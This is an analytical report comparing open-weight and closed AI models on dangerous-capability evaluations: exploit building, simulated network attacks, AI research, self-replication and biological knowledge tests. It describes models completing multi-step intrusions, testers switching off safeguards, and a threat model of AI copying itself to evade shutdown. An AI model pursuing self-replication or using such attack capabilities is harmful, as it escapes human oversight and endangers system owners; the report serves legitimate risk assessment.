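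A tester who stopped after the first run would have concluded that Z.ai's new model was almost harmless. Such mistakes nearly always make a model look weaker than it is, and they are probably more common with open-weight models, which outside testers have to set up themselves. An attacker can keep adjusting the settings until the model works. The Japanese institute warns that failing to find a capability under one set of conditions does not mean the model lacks it.

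The table compares the main ExploitBench results. The figures for the Japanese, CAISI and Z.ai tests of GLM-5.3 come from 日本時事新聞, and Mythos Preview's averages come from the news site gentic.news. Kimi K3's average is converted from its percentage score.

| Model | Tester | Attempts per task | Average score out of 16 | Tasks with full code execution, out of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Japanese institute | 1 | 3.37 | 0 |
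| Kimi K3 | UK AISI / CAISI | Not stated | 5.1 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Japanese institute | 1 | 5.22 | At most 1 |
| GLM-5.3 | Japanese institute | 1 | 8.34 | 7 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | Not stated | 8.70 | Not stated |
| GLM-5.3 | CAISI | Best of 3 | 9.8 | Not stated |
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic, checked by the benchmark's creators | 3 in each of two versions | 9.55 and 9.90 | 21 in any attempt |

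Mythos Preview's two averages come from two versions of the test. In the higher-scoring version, the testing software prompts the model to keep going if it stops early and to finish when its budget is running out.

CAISI's 9.8 looks like a tie with Mythos Preview, but CAISI counted only the best of three attempts at each task, whereas Mythos Preview's figures are averages over all attempts. Taking the best of several attempts can raise a score a great deal. If a model has a chance p of succeeding each time, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in n attempts is

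1 − (1 − p)^n.

A model that succeeds in 20% of single attempts would succeed at least once in three attempts 49% of the time. The Japanese result and Z.ai's own figure are therefore a better guide to the average, and they put GLM-5.3 about one point behind Mythos Preview. The two figures agree, so Z.ai probably did not greatly exaggerate.

The gap is wider at the top of the scale. GLM-5.3 achieved full code execution on seven of 41 tasks in the Japanese test, about a third as many as Mythos Preview. The different number of attempts could explain part of this. The formula predicts that GLM-5.3 would succeed on about 18 tasks after three attempts, but that is probably far too high, since a model that fails a task once tends to fail it again. The joint British and American test also found the leading models succeeding on 20 of 41 samples, apparently with one attempt per task. GLM-5.3 most likely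 did not match Mythos Preview at finishing exploits, but it did finish some, which no earlier open-weight model in these tests had done.

Some of GLM-5.3's success may also come from memorization. The flaws in ExploitBench are public, so the training data may have included expert analyses of them or even exploits. The benchmark cannot distinguish recall from reasoning, which makes it weaker evidence about unknown flaws. This limitation matters less for attacks on known flaws that system owners have not patched, because memorized knowledge is useful to an attacker there too.

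The test also ran V8 by itself. A real browser has further layers of protection, and an attacker who controls V8 does not yet control the whole computer. But the ability extends beyond this benchmark. In October, Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build working exploits for Firefox from fixes that had not yet reached users.

### How long the jump took to spread

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, 129 days after the announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April. It released the weights at the end of August, about 143 days after the Mythos Preview announcement. The second figure is the better measure of warning time because Z.ai could control who used the model until it released the weights.

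The five-month lag is far shorter than the 11 months the old trend suggested, and GLM-5.3's weights were public about ten weeks before the earliest date in Cheng and colleagues' forecast. The lag is also close to the four- and five-month lags UK AISI had measured on easier tasks, so in this one case, a sudden advance at the frontier seems to have reached open-weight models about as quickly as ordinary progress did. This comparison somewhat overstates how quickly GLM-5.3 caught up, since it did not fully equal Mythos Preview.

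Epoch AI's October estimate of six to seven months is longer mainly because it counts to October, two months after GLM-5.3's announcement. It measures how outdated today's best open-weight model is, while the five-month figure measures how long defenders had before the ability became public.

GLM-5.3's ranking also depends on which skills are tested. On ExploitBench, it scored well above GPT-5.5, which averaged about 5.5 according to gentic.news, but on Epoch AI's broader cyber index it scored slightly below GPT-5.5. GLM-5.3 therefore seems unusually good at building exploits compared with its other cyber skills, and Z.ai had deliberately trained it on cyber tasks. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) also reports that the model did worse than Western models on other security and coding benchmarks.

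The lag looks longer still for attacks with many dependent steps. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 achieved the strongest result the security company Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model on such attacks, but that closed models had achieved similar results since GPT-5.2 in December 2025. That would be a lag of about eight months. *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (AsiaOne, 2026) also reports that GLM-5.3 trailed the leading models.

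How much warning defenders had also depends on how good a model must be at building exploits before it is dangerous. If one working exploit for widely used software is enough, open-weight models reached that level within five months of Mythos Preview. If a model must be able to exploit about half of the flaws it is given, GLM-5.3 fell short in the single-attempt results, and the lag was still growing when the Japanese institute published its test. The lower level is enough for an attacker with one target and one suitable flaw, while a group that wanted to attack many kinds of software at once would need something closer to the higher level.

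Anthropic had an internal version of Mythos Preview before 7 April, but governments and outside defenders could use that extra time only if Anthropic told them about it.

One case is not enough to predict the next jump, especially since its timing depended heavily on Z.ai's decision to train for cyber skills and then publish the weights. A forecaster who looked only at Kimi K3 in July would have greatly overestimated the time left, while one who extrapolated from GLM-5.3 could underestimate it. The next open-weight model to lead in general capability will also not necessarily lead in exploit-building, as illustrated by Moonshot's deliberate weakening of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

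### The lag in finding flaws

It is much less clear that followers are behind at finding flaws. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, ahead of the closed models Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but scores this close to the ceiling are a poor way to rank models. Some of the differences in score may also come from models crashing the program through a flaw other than the one described. Anthropic has reported that frontier models can crash the program more than 95% of the time if any flaw counts, and Epoch AI suspects that the instructions do not make it clear that only the described flaw counts.

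Z.ai also ran GLM-5.3 on real software and reported 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, according to SC Media. It rated 1,097 of them as medium severity or worse, and some were about 40 years old. Across 21 organisations with access to Mythos Preview, the count of serious flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Project Glasswing has found more than 10,000 flaws in all.

Totals like these mostly show that a model can find many flaws when someone pays for a large search. They don't compare models well because the number of flaws found depends on how much software the model examines and for how long. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to Project Glasswing, and Epoch AI thinks earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending.

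The curl project's experience offers some support for that view. Curl is a widely used data-transfer program whose code is among the most heavily checked in the world. Its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI tools when they tried Mythos Preview, which found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems at a more advanced level than the earlier tools. The security start-up AISLE went further and said that some small open-weight models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview. But recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program, so AISLE's result does not show that the small models match Mythos Preview.

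A weaker model can also partly compensate by searching more often. Suppose a stronger model has a 20% chance of finding a particular flaw in each search and a weaker one has a 5% chance. By the formula above, the stronger model needs 11 searches for a 90% chance of success, and the weaker one needs 45. If each search with the weaker model costs a quarter as much, reaching that 90% chance costs about the same with either model. This assumes that the weaker model has some chance of success on every search, and more searches won't help if it cannot understand the flaw at all.

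Extra searches also produce more false alarms, which someone has to check. Skill at building exploits helps with this, since a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's main advantage in finding flaws was that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious. A follower that catches up in building exploits should gain some of the same advantage.

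Memory complicates tests of finding flaws even more than it complicates ExploitBench. Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on open-source programs into which researchers had deliberately inserted flaws. In roughly 80% of the successful runs it examined, the model used code reconstructed from memory, Pogorelec reports. Sometimes the remembered code gave the model an early clue, and sometimes it supported a conclusion the model had already reached. A model that remembers the original program can detect what the researchers changed, but this doesn't help it find flaws that were already in the original, which are the kind an attacker looking for unknown flaws would need. Tests with inserted flaws can therefore overstate how well any model finds new ones. Irregular has seen the same behaviour in closed models, so the problem is not limited to followers.

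## Working alone through long tasks

ExploitBench gives a model one flaw and one goal, but an attack on an organisation takes many steps, most of which depend on earlier ones. A model that can carry out each step separately may still fail to complete the whole sequence. Researchers therefore test autonomy, the ability to work through a long task without human help, as a separate capability.

### How small errors compound

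If a model completes each step with probability p, and any failure ends the attempt, its chance of completing n steps is

p^n.

A model that is 99% reliable per step has a 72% chance of completing 32 steps, while one that is 95% reliable has a 19% chance. The first model has an even chance of completing 69 steps, while the second has an even chance of completing about 13. A test of single steps would show a gap of only four percentage points, although the first model can handle tasks five times as long. A follower that nearly matches the leader on short tests could therefore be far behind on long ones.

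Models can also notice and repair their mistakes, and this ability is much of what people call persistence. If the 95% model repaired four out of five of its errors, only 1% of steps would end the attempt, and it would do as well as the 99% model.

The formula also assumes that failures are independent, which they often aren't. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports GPT-5's results on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A model that lacks a necessary skill fails at the same point every time, however well it does the other steps.

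### Time horizons

METR summarises a model's autonomy as a time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. To measure length, METR times skilled professionals on tasks that come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time and finds where the curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks rather than how long the model works, and a model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes two-hour tasks much faster than a person does.

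In June 2025, METR published horizons for six open-weight models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, the Chinese company that makes the Qwen models. It ran each model eight times on 131 longer tasks and added a set of very short ones. METR measured Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. Its horizon was 58 minutes, according to a reader's comment on *How far behind are open models*, a 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks. The lags in the table run from the release of the first closed model in METR's data with at least the same horizon to the release of the open model.

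| Open-weight model | Released | Horizon | Leading closed model at the time | Its horizon | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 5 min | o1-preview | 22 min | 18 months |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 18 min | o1 | 39 min | 3.4 months |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 27 min | o1 | 39 min | 3.0 months |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | May 2025 | 31 min | o3 | 92 min | 5.7 months |
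| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 58 min | GPT-5 | 137 min | About 7 months |

The lag fell sharply in late 2024 and then seems to have grown, but the individual figures are uncertain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's horizon was only 15 seconds shorter than DeepSeek-V3's, and counting from Claude 3.5 Sonnet would raise DeepSeek-V3's lag from 3.4 to 6.2 months. METR's 95% interval for DeepSeek-R1-0528's horizon runs from 13 to 64 minutes, which corresponds to a lag of six weeks to eleven months. The open-weight horizons may also be too low, because METR spent only about one working day per model on elicitation (bringing out what a model can do) and had spent longer on some earlier models.

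A six-month lag makes a large difference in what models can do. The frontier's horizon has been doubling about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that pace, a model six months behind the frontier handles tasks about a third as long. The ratio between DeepSeek-R1-0528 and o3 is roughly the same.

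METR's public log, which runs to May 2026, lists no open-weight model after Kimi K2 Thinking. The test was also running out of hard tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, out of 228 in total, but by May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

More recently, the safety research firm Lyptus Research applied METR's method to offensive cybersecurity with the help of ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the horizon for such work has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex had reached about three hours. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* puts the open-weight GLM-5, an earlier model in Z.ai's series, 5.7 months behind the closed frontier. That lag equals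 one doubling time, so GLM-5 could handle tasks about half as long as the frontier trend would suggest for the same date.

How much computing a tester allows can matter more than this lag. The Lyptus researchers gave each model 2 million tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. When they reran GPT-5.3-Codex's failed tasks with 10 million, its horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, about ten months of progress on the trend since 2024. Part of the gain may come from having a second try, because the researchers reran only the failures. Still, someone who gives a slightly outdated model many more tokens might do better than the published horizons suggest, provided the model can use them. In 2025 METR expected little benefit from more tokens for five of the six open-weight models it tested.

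### A simulated attack in 32 steps

A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which testers can watch a whole attack. UK AISI built one called "The Last Ones", with about 20 machines in four sub-networks. The attacker starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps in sequence, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model gets ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens.

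GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, about as far as Opus 4.5. In the joint test by UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the leading American models averaged 28.5 steps. The figures for Opus 4.6 and the first version of Mythos Preview come from Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*. The third column gives the reliability per step that would produce each average if all steps were equally hard and any failure ended the run.

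| Model | Average steps completed | Implied reliability per step | Full completions in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 11 | 92.3% | Not stated |
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 16 | 95.3% | Not stated |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 17 | 95.8% | 1 |
| Mythos Preview, first version (April 2026) | 22 | 97.6% | 3 |
| Leading American models, July 2026 | 28.5 | 99.3% | 6 and 7 for the best two |

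A difference of seven percentage points per step is enough to separate a model that usually stops a third of the way through from one that usually finishes. If all steps were equally hard, Kimi K3 would complete the whole task in about 25% of attempts, Mythos Preview in 46% and the leaders in 80%. The testers saw fewer full completions than that, which suggests that some of the later steps are harder than average, though ten attempts are too few to prove much.

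Kimi K3's result is closer to the frontier than the July gap suggests. Its average falls between that of Opus 4.6, which came out about five months earlier, and that of the first Mythos Preview, which came out about three months earlier. Its one success in ten is compatible with a success rate like Mythos Preview's, since a model that succeeds 30% of the time would succeed at most once in ten attempts about 15% of the time. But the frontier had advanced by July. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview had doubled the original success rate and solved a second range, which simulates an industrial control system, in three of ten attempts.

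An attacker may need only one success. If each attempt has a 10% chance of succeeding, 22 independent attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success. Retries are also affordable. AISI estimated that a full-length run cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with about $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6. But retries help little when a model keeps getting stuck at the same step, and on a real network a failed attempt could alert the owner.

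"The Last Ones" is easier than a well-defended network because it has nobody watching for intruders, no defensive tools, and no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. Its builders also included a path that leads to the goal. UK AISI / CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directs it and gives it access to the network. The result doesn't show whether the model could gain that access itself or stay in the network unnoticed.

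### Attacks based on real incidents

Irregular's CyScenarioBench uses scenarios drawn from real incidents, in which a model must choose its approach, coordinate interdependent steps and recover when an approach fails. Pogorelec reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of the 13 scenarios at least once and refused none. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that its predecessor, GLM-5.2, did best on the company's short, bounded tasks, solving three of them.

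Counting scenarios solved at least once is generous to GLM-5.3. Even if it had succeeded on every attempt at those three scenarios, its average success rate over all 13 would be only 23%. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the closed model GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 27% on CyScenarioBench and GPT-6 Astra averaged 59%. AsiaOne reports that GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment. The tests were not identical, so comparing nine of ten with three of 13 gives only a rough idea of the gap between GPT-6 Astra and GLM-5.3.

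The eight-month lag counted from GPT-5.2 may be an overestimate, because GLM-5.3 may have matched a later closed model. Irregular saw closed models keep improving at these attacks through 2026.

### Whether followers lag further on long tasks

AISI provides the cleanest comparison because it gave the same models both kinds of test. GLM-5.2's lag grew from four months on short cyber tasks to almost seven on the range. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on short tasks, but on the range it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier in cyber skill even when it was new. GLM-5.3 fits the same pattern. AsiaOne reports that NIST put its overall cyber lag at about four months, while Irregular's scenarios imply a lag of eight months.

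Kimi K3 is an exception, because it never finished an exploit on ExploitBench but was only three to five months behind on "The Last Ones". The builders of that range deliberately put weaknesses in it, so a model may get far without being able to build the difficult exploits that ExploitBench requires.

AISI treats the range comparison as weaker evidence than its short tasks because it has only a few ranges. It also cautions that a model may stall because it lacks the cyber skill for a particular step or because it can't keep planning and acting over such a long task. GLM-5.2 needed slightly fewer tokens than any other model to reach step 7 and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled. An accumulation of small errors would probably have slowed it gradually, so the sudden stop looks more like a missing skill. But a model can also stop suddenly if it loses track of its plan once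 its record of the work grows long. Testers could start GLM-5.2 just beyond the step where it stalled. If it then carried on for many steps, difficulty sustaining long tasks would be an unlikely explanation for the stall.

The cause of the stall matters for forecasting because a developer could teach a single missing skill with a few weeks of targeted training, and the model might then suddenly get much further. Weak persistence would probably also show up in harmless work. GLM-5.2's low score on the program-rewriting benchmark PortBench is some sign of this, although it could also reflect weaker programming.

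Some of the extra lag may also arise because most tests of long tasks are private, rather than because the tasks are long. Open-weight models generally lag by 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks, so a lag of six or seven months in time horizon is not unusual. AISI's comparison avoids much of this problem because its short tasks also come from the institute's own suite, and AISI still found an extra lag of two to three months on long tasks. Open-weight models therefore probably trail somewhat further on long attacks than on short tasks. Most estimates of their lag on long attacks fall between five and eight months, but the evidence comes from a handful of models.

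### A harder network in December

By the time an open-weight model had completed "The Last Ones" once, UK AISI needed a harder test for frontier models. It spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network that follows many recommended security practices. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the aim as seeing whether a model can find its own way through a network with no deliberately planted route. The security firm SpecterOps helped build the network, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

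Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behavior the institute had not seen in its earlier ranges.

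In Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the test network had no security team watching it, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The testers had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result is a poor guide to what customers can do with GPT-6.2 Astra. It is a reasonable guide to what people could do with an open-weight model of equal ability, because its developer could not enforce safeguards on downloaded copies.

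AISI tested only these three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, so it is unknown how far other models trail on it. GLM-5.3 would probably fail, because even GPT-5.6 Sol, which appears stronger on Irregular's scenarios, never succeeded. If the lag of five to eight months on earlier tests also applied here, an open-weight model would match the Astra models in the spring or summer of 2027. But closed models went from no successes to success in every completed run within a few releases, and open-weight models could improve just as abruptly.

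### AI research and self-replication

Two other autonomous abilities worry safety researchers because they could make AI harder to control. A model that can do AI research could speed up the development of more capable models, and a model that can copy itself to other computers could be hard to shut down.

METR's 2025 tests of DeepSeek and Qwen included RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks. METR combined the results with those from other software tasks, so its time horizons do not show how far the models lag in AI research alone. Those tasks also have clear goals that a computer can score. More open-ended research is still difficult even for frontier models. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November 2026 tests, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful.

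AI is nevertheless already speeding up research at the frontier. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's findings at Anthropic. METR concluded that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's own contribution probably explains most of the increase. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

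If the estimate is right, the same lag in months now covers about twice as much progress as before. Followers may get a similar boost later, once their own models are good enough to help with research. Until then, they would have to improve faster than they did in 2025 to keep the lag from growing.

Self-replication requires a model to obtain its own weights, get access to suitable computers, install itself there and keep running. Cyber ranges test some of the skills involved, such as moving between machines, but not the whole sequence, so a lag on "The Last Ones" is only weak evidence of a lag in self-replication. Open-weight models have an advantage over closed models because their weights are already public, so they would not need to steal them. They would still need powerful hardware. GLM-5.2 has about 750 billion parameters, so at one byte each its weights alone take up about 750 gigabytes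 of memory, far more than an ordinary office computer has.

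## Biological knowledge in question-and-answer tests

A cyber range lets a model attempt an entire attack, because the attack happens on computers. A biological weapon has to be made in a laboratory, so most biology tests measure what a model knows and leave out the physical work. Trials in which people use a model's help come closer to the real task, but they are slow and expensive. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, found that automatically graded questions made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

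### How the tests work

The simplest tests consist of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. One is WMDP, the weapons-knowledge test whose scores rose closely with general ability in 2024. Ho and Berg think many of its questions resemble a science quiz, possibly because its makers wanted a tool for unlearning research more than a measure of practical skill.

Troubleshooting tests measure whether a model can work out what to do about an experiment that has gone wrong. LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, includes a version in which the model looks for errors that the test's makers inserted into published laboratory protocols. Ho and Berg doubt that these artificial errors resemble real ones, and point out that a would-be attacker could look up the correct protocol.

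In agent tasks, the model works on a computer with biological software. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, built a set of these tasks called ABC-Bench. One task tests whether a model can design pieces of DNA that fit together correctly, and another tests whether it could get a hazardous DNA order past suppliers' screening. Programs or other AI models grade the designs, and nobody makes any DNA.

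Developers often combine several kinds of test. The Future of Life Institute (2025) lists the tests OpenAI ran on GPT-5. They ranged from long written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat to troubleshooting based on real laboratory mistakes.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in 2025. Its 322 questions, many with images, are about practical problems in virology laboratories. They cover methods that could be used for both medicine and weapons, but leave out openly hazardous material. The questions are meant to be impossible to answer by searching the internet. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

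OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% in early 2025 and did better than 94% of the experts on the questions they had answered. In April 2026, a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 52.0%, the highest result SecureBio had measured. GPT-5.5 outscored every expert, as Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had earlier.

The experts' average is low partly because of how the test is scored. Each question offers several statements, and an answer counts only if it includes every correct statement and no incorrect one, so small errors compound. If the judgements are independent, a score of 22.1% on questions with six statements corresponds to judging about 78% of statements correctly. The same calculation gives 87% for o3 and 90% for GPT-5.5. The models still lead the experts, but by less than a score more than twice as high suggests.

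### Open-weight scores beside closed ones

SecureBio's public dashboard shows results spanning more than three years and nine companies. SecureBio also combines these results into a Bio Capabilities Index, using the same method as Epoch AI's general index. Such an index could in principle measure a lag for biology, but it would have to treat refusals consistently, and refusals are a serious problem.

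Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results on four SecureBio tests for 13 open-weight models, including the company's own Beam. The table compares the best of them with SecureBio's scores for GPT-5.5. The expert figures are SecureBio's reference points, mostly from experts who answered only questions in their own fields. All scores are percentages.

| Test | Subject | Experts | GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Best open-weight model | Time taken to match GPT-5.5 |
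|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Routine laboratory methods | 33 | 56.2 | 59.3 (Kimi K3, July 2026) | About 3 months |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Laboratory work with dangerous pathogens | 31 | 64.7 | 61.0 (Beam, November 2026) | Not matched after 7 months |
| World-Class Biology | Rare expert knowledge | 14 | 53.2 | 47.9 (Kimi K3, July 2026) | Not matched after 7 months |
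| VCT | Practical virology | 22.1 (full), 21.1 (text only) | 52.0 (full) | 56.4 (GLM-5.2, June 2026, text only) | Not comparable |

It is tempting to conclude that followers catch up quickly on routine biology and slowly on the specialised knowledge that matters more for weapons. The tests are too small to support this. A score p on N questions has a standard error of roughly

√(p(1 − p)/N),

which is about five percentage points for a score near 60% on 100 questions. Beam trailed GPT-5.5 by 3.7 points on the pathogen test. SecureBio's own margins are much narrower, at 0.2 points in this case, but a margin that small can only reflect how much the score varied when the model took the same questions again. It can't show how the model would do on a different set of questions about the same subject.

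The two sets of results also come from different testers. Reflection AI used a version of the pathogen test from July 2026, three months after SecureBio tested GPT-5.5. It had three open-weight models grade the written answers in World-Class Biology, which may have been more or less strict than SecureBio's graders. On the VCT, the open-weight models being tested answered 107 text-only questions from a revised version, while GPT-5.5 took the full original with images. GLM-5.2's higher score therefore doesn't show that it knows more virology than GPT-5.5.

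Reflection AI has an interest in the results too. It justified releasing Beam partly by arguing that Beam adds little risk beyond that of existing open-weight models, and this argument is stronger if those models score well.

Refusals create even more uncertainty. GPT-5.5 refused almost no questions in the tests in the table, in part because OpenAI had switched off its biological content filter for SecureBio. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, refused more than half of the molecular biology questions but did better than GPT-5.5 on the rest. If the questions it answered were typical, a closed model had reached GPT-5.5's level almost a year earlier, and open-weight models took 14 months to match that level instead of three. If Opus 4 mostly refused the harder questions, its high score is weak evidence of its overall ability. The published figures don't show which is true.

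World-Class Biology has the same problem. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, refused about 16% of the questions and scored 56.2% on the rest. If refusals counted as wrong answers, it would score about 47%, almost the same as Kimi K3, and the lag would be seven months. No open-weight model in Reflection AI's comparison had matched GPT-5.2's score without refusals by November 2026, 11 months after its release.

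The lag in biological knowledge could therefore be from about three months to more than a year, and the data are too thin for a firm estimate. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* puts closed models around four months ahead of open-weight ones. But it gives no biology scores to support this, and the figure is the same as Epoch AI's estimate for general ability in May. Many trailing developers also publish little. In June 2025, Ho and Berg knew of no biological risk tests that DeepSeek or Alibaba had reported.

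The cyber results cannot fill this gap, because the lags that UK AISI found cover only cyber tasks, and a model can improve at those without improving in biology. GLM-5.3 was far better than GLM-5.2 at building exploits, but it scored lower on both virology and human pathogens in Reflection AI's results. The drop may be due to chance, but there is no sign that the biology scores rose with the cyber ones.

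### SaferAI's evaluation of GLM-5.2

In 2026, the non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on offensive cyber tasks and on biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, compared it with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and recorded refusals. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, which draws on a TechCrunch report, describes GLM-5.2 as only a few months behind the two closed models in cyber and biology. That fits the other evidence, but "a few months", with no separate score for biology, doesn't narrow the range much.

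The models differed far more in their refusals than in their capabilities. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, while Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber benchmark with it. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos concluded that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk". A member of the public with a dangerous question may get more help from a slightly weaker model that answers than from a stronger one that refuses.

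GLM-5.2 does refuse some requests. CAISI found that it answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often and in more detail than American ones. On BioTIER, SecureBio's test of whether models refuse the right biology questions, Reflection AI found that GLM-5.2 refused at most 36% of the high-risk requests. These results may differ from SaferAI's because the tasks were worded differently. In CAISI's cyber tests, GLM-5.2 refused most requests that stated a malicious purpose, but it never refused to work on an exploit when the task was presented as a technical exercise.

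### Why equal scores may hide unequal ability

A follower could match a closed model on all of these tests and still be well behind it. One reason is saturation, which occurs when scores crowd near a test's maximum. Ho and Berg found that by June 2025 most public multiple-choice tests of biological risk, including WMDP, were saturated. The VCT was the main exception.

The formula behind the Epoch index shows how large the effect can be. At the recent pace, a follower at 150 points is almost nine months behind a leader at 160. On an easy test with a difficulty of 120 and a slope of 0.1, they would score 95% and 98%, which most readers would call a tie. On a test with a difficulty of 155 and the same slope, they would score 38% and 62%.

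Some of SecureBio's newer tests may be approaching this point for open-weight models. On the ABC-Bench task of designing DNA pieces, 11 of the 13 models in Reflection AI's comparison solved all ten problems at least once in three attempts, and three of them succeeded on every attempt. On the pathogen test, five models from five developers scored between 60% and 61%. GPT-5.5's higher score suggests that improvement was still possible, but such similar scores could also mean that many of the remaining questions are ambiguous or have disputed answers.

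Comparing models with human experts sets a much lower ceiling. All 13 open-weight models beat the 31% expert reference on the pathogen test, and the weakest scored 48.3%. A rule based only on whether a model outperforms experts would treat that model and GPT-5.5 as equally dangerous, although their scores differ by 16 points. SecureBio's *When AI outgrows our best scientists* calls measuring abilities beyond those of all human experts one of the field's most pressing problems.

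Ho and Berg's more basic objection is that high scores are hard to interpret, even on a test hard enough to distinguish between strong models. A model that does badly probably adds little risk, but one that does well may or may not be able to help an amateur make a weapon. This is because written tests don't measure physical skill or access to a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to assemble unnoticed.

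They don't take this as proof that the risk is small. Some tacit know-how can be put into words, and the VCT was designed to test it, so they consider the VCT considerably more informative than LAB-Bench or WMDP. They add that virologists don't seem to regard manual skill as a much bigger obstacle than other obstacles. They conclude that the tests gave no strong evidence that chatbots could enable amateurs to build biological weapons, but made the possibility plausible enough to justify Anthropic's stricter safeguards for Opus 4.

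A lag on the VCT likewise measures only how long a follower takes to match a model such as GPT-5.5 at answering separate, self-contained questions. To guide someone through months of laboratory work, a model would also have to keep track of the project and notice when its earlier advice had been wrong. Open-weight models seem to trail further behind on long cyber tasks than on short ones. The same could be true in biology, but none of these tests would show it.

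### Specialised biological models

AI systems other than chatbots could also help with biological weapons. Researchers train models on protein structures or genetic sequences and use them to predict how molecules behave or to design new ones. These models are valuable in medicine, and the groups that build them often publish them in full.

For specialized biology models, the lag between closed and open models is largely unrelated to the lag for chatbots. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, and an open-source counterpart, Boltz-1, followed after six months, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). In other cases the leading model is itself open, so there is no lag. NTI (2026) reports that the University of Washington released RFdiffusion3, a protein-design model about ten times faster than its predecessor, as open-source software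 in December 2025.

*Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026) summarises survey findings from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Of 375 specialised biological tools, only 3%, or about 11, had any safeguards. Reviewers rated 23% of the highest-performing tools as having high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. About one in seven of the highest-performing tools was therefore both fully open source and rated as having high potential for misuse. This estimate may be based on a small number of tools, since 61.5% is what eight out of 13 would give. The ratings are also judgements about what a tool could contribute, and do not show that anyone has used one to cause harm.

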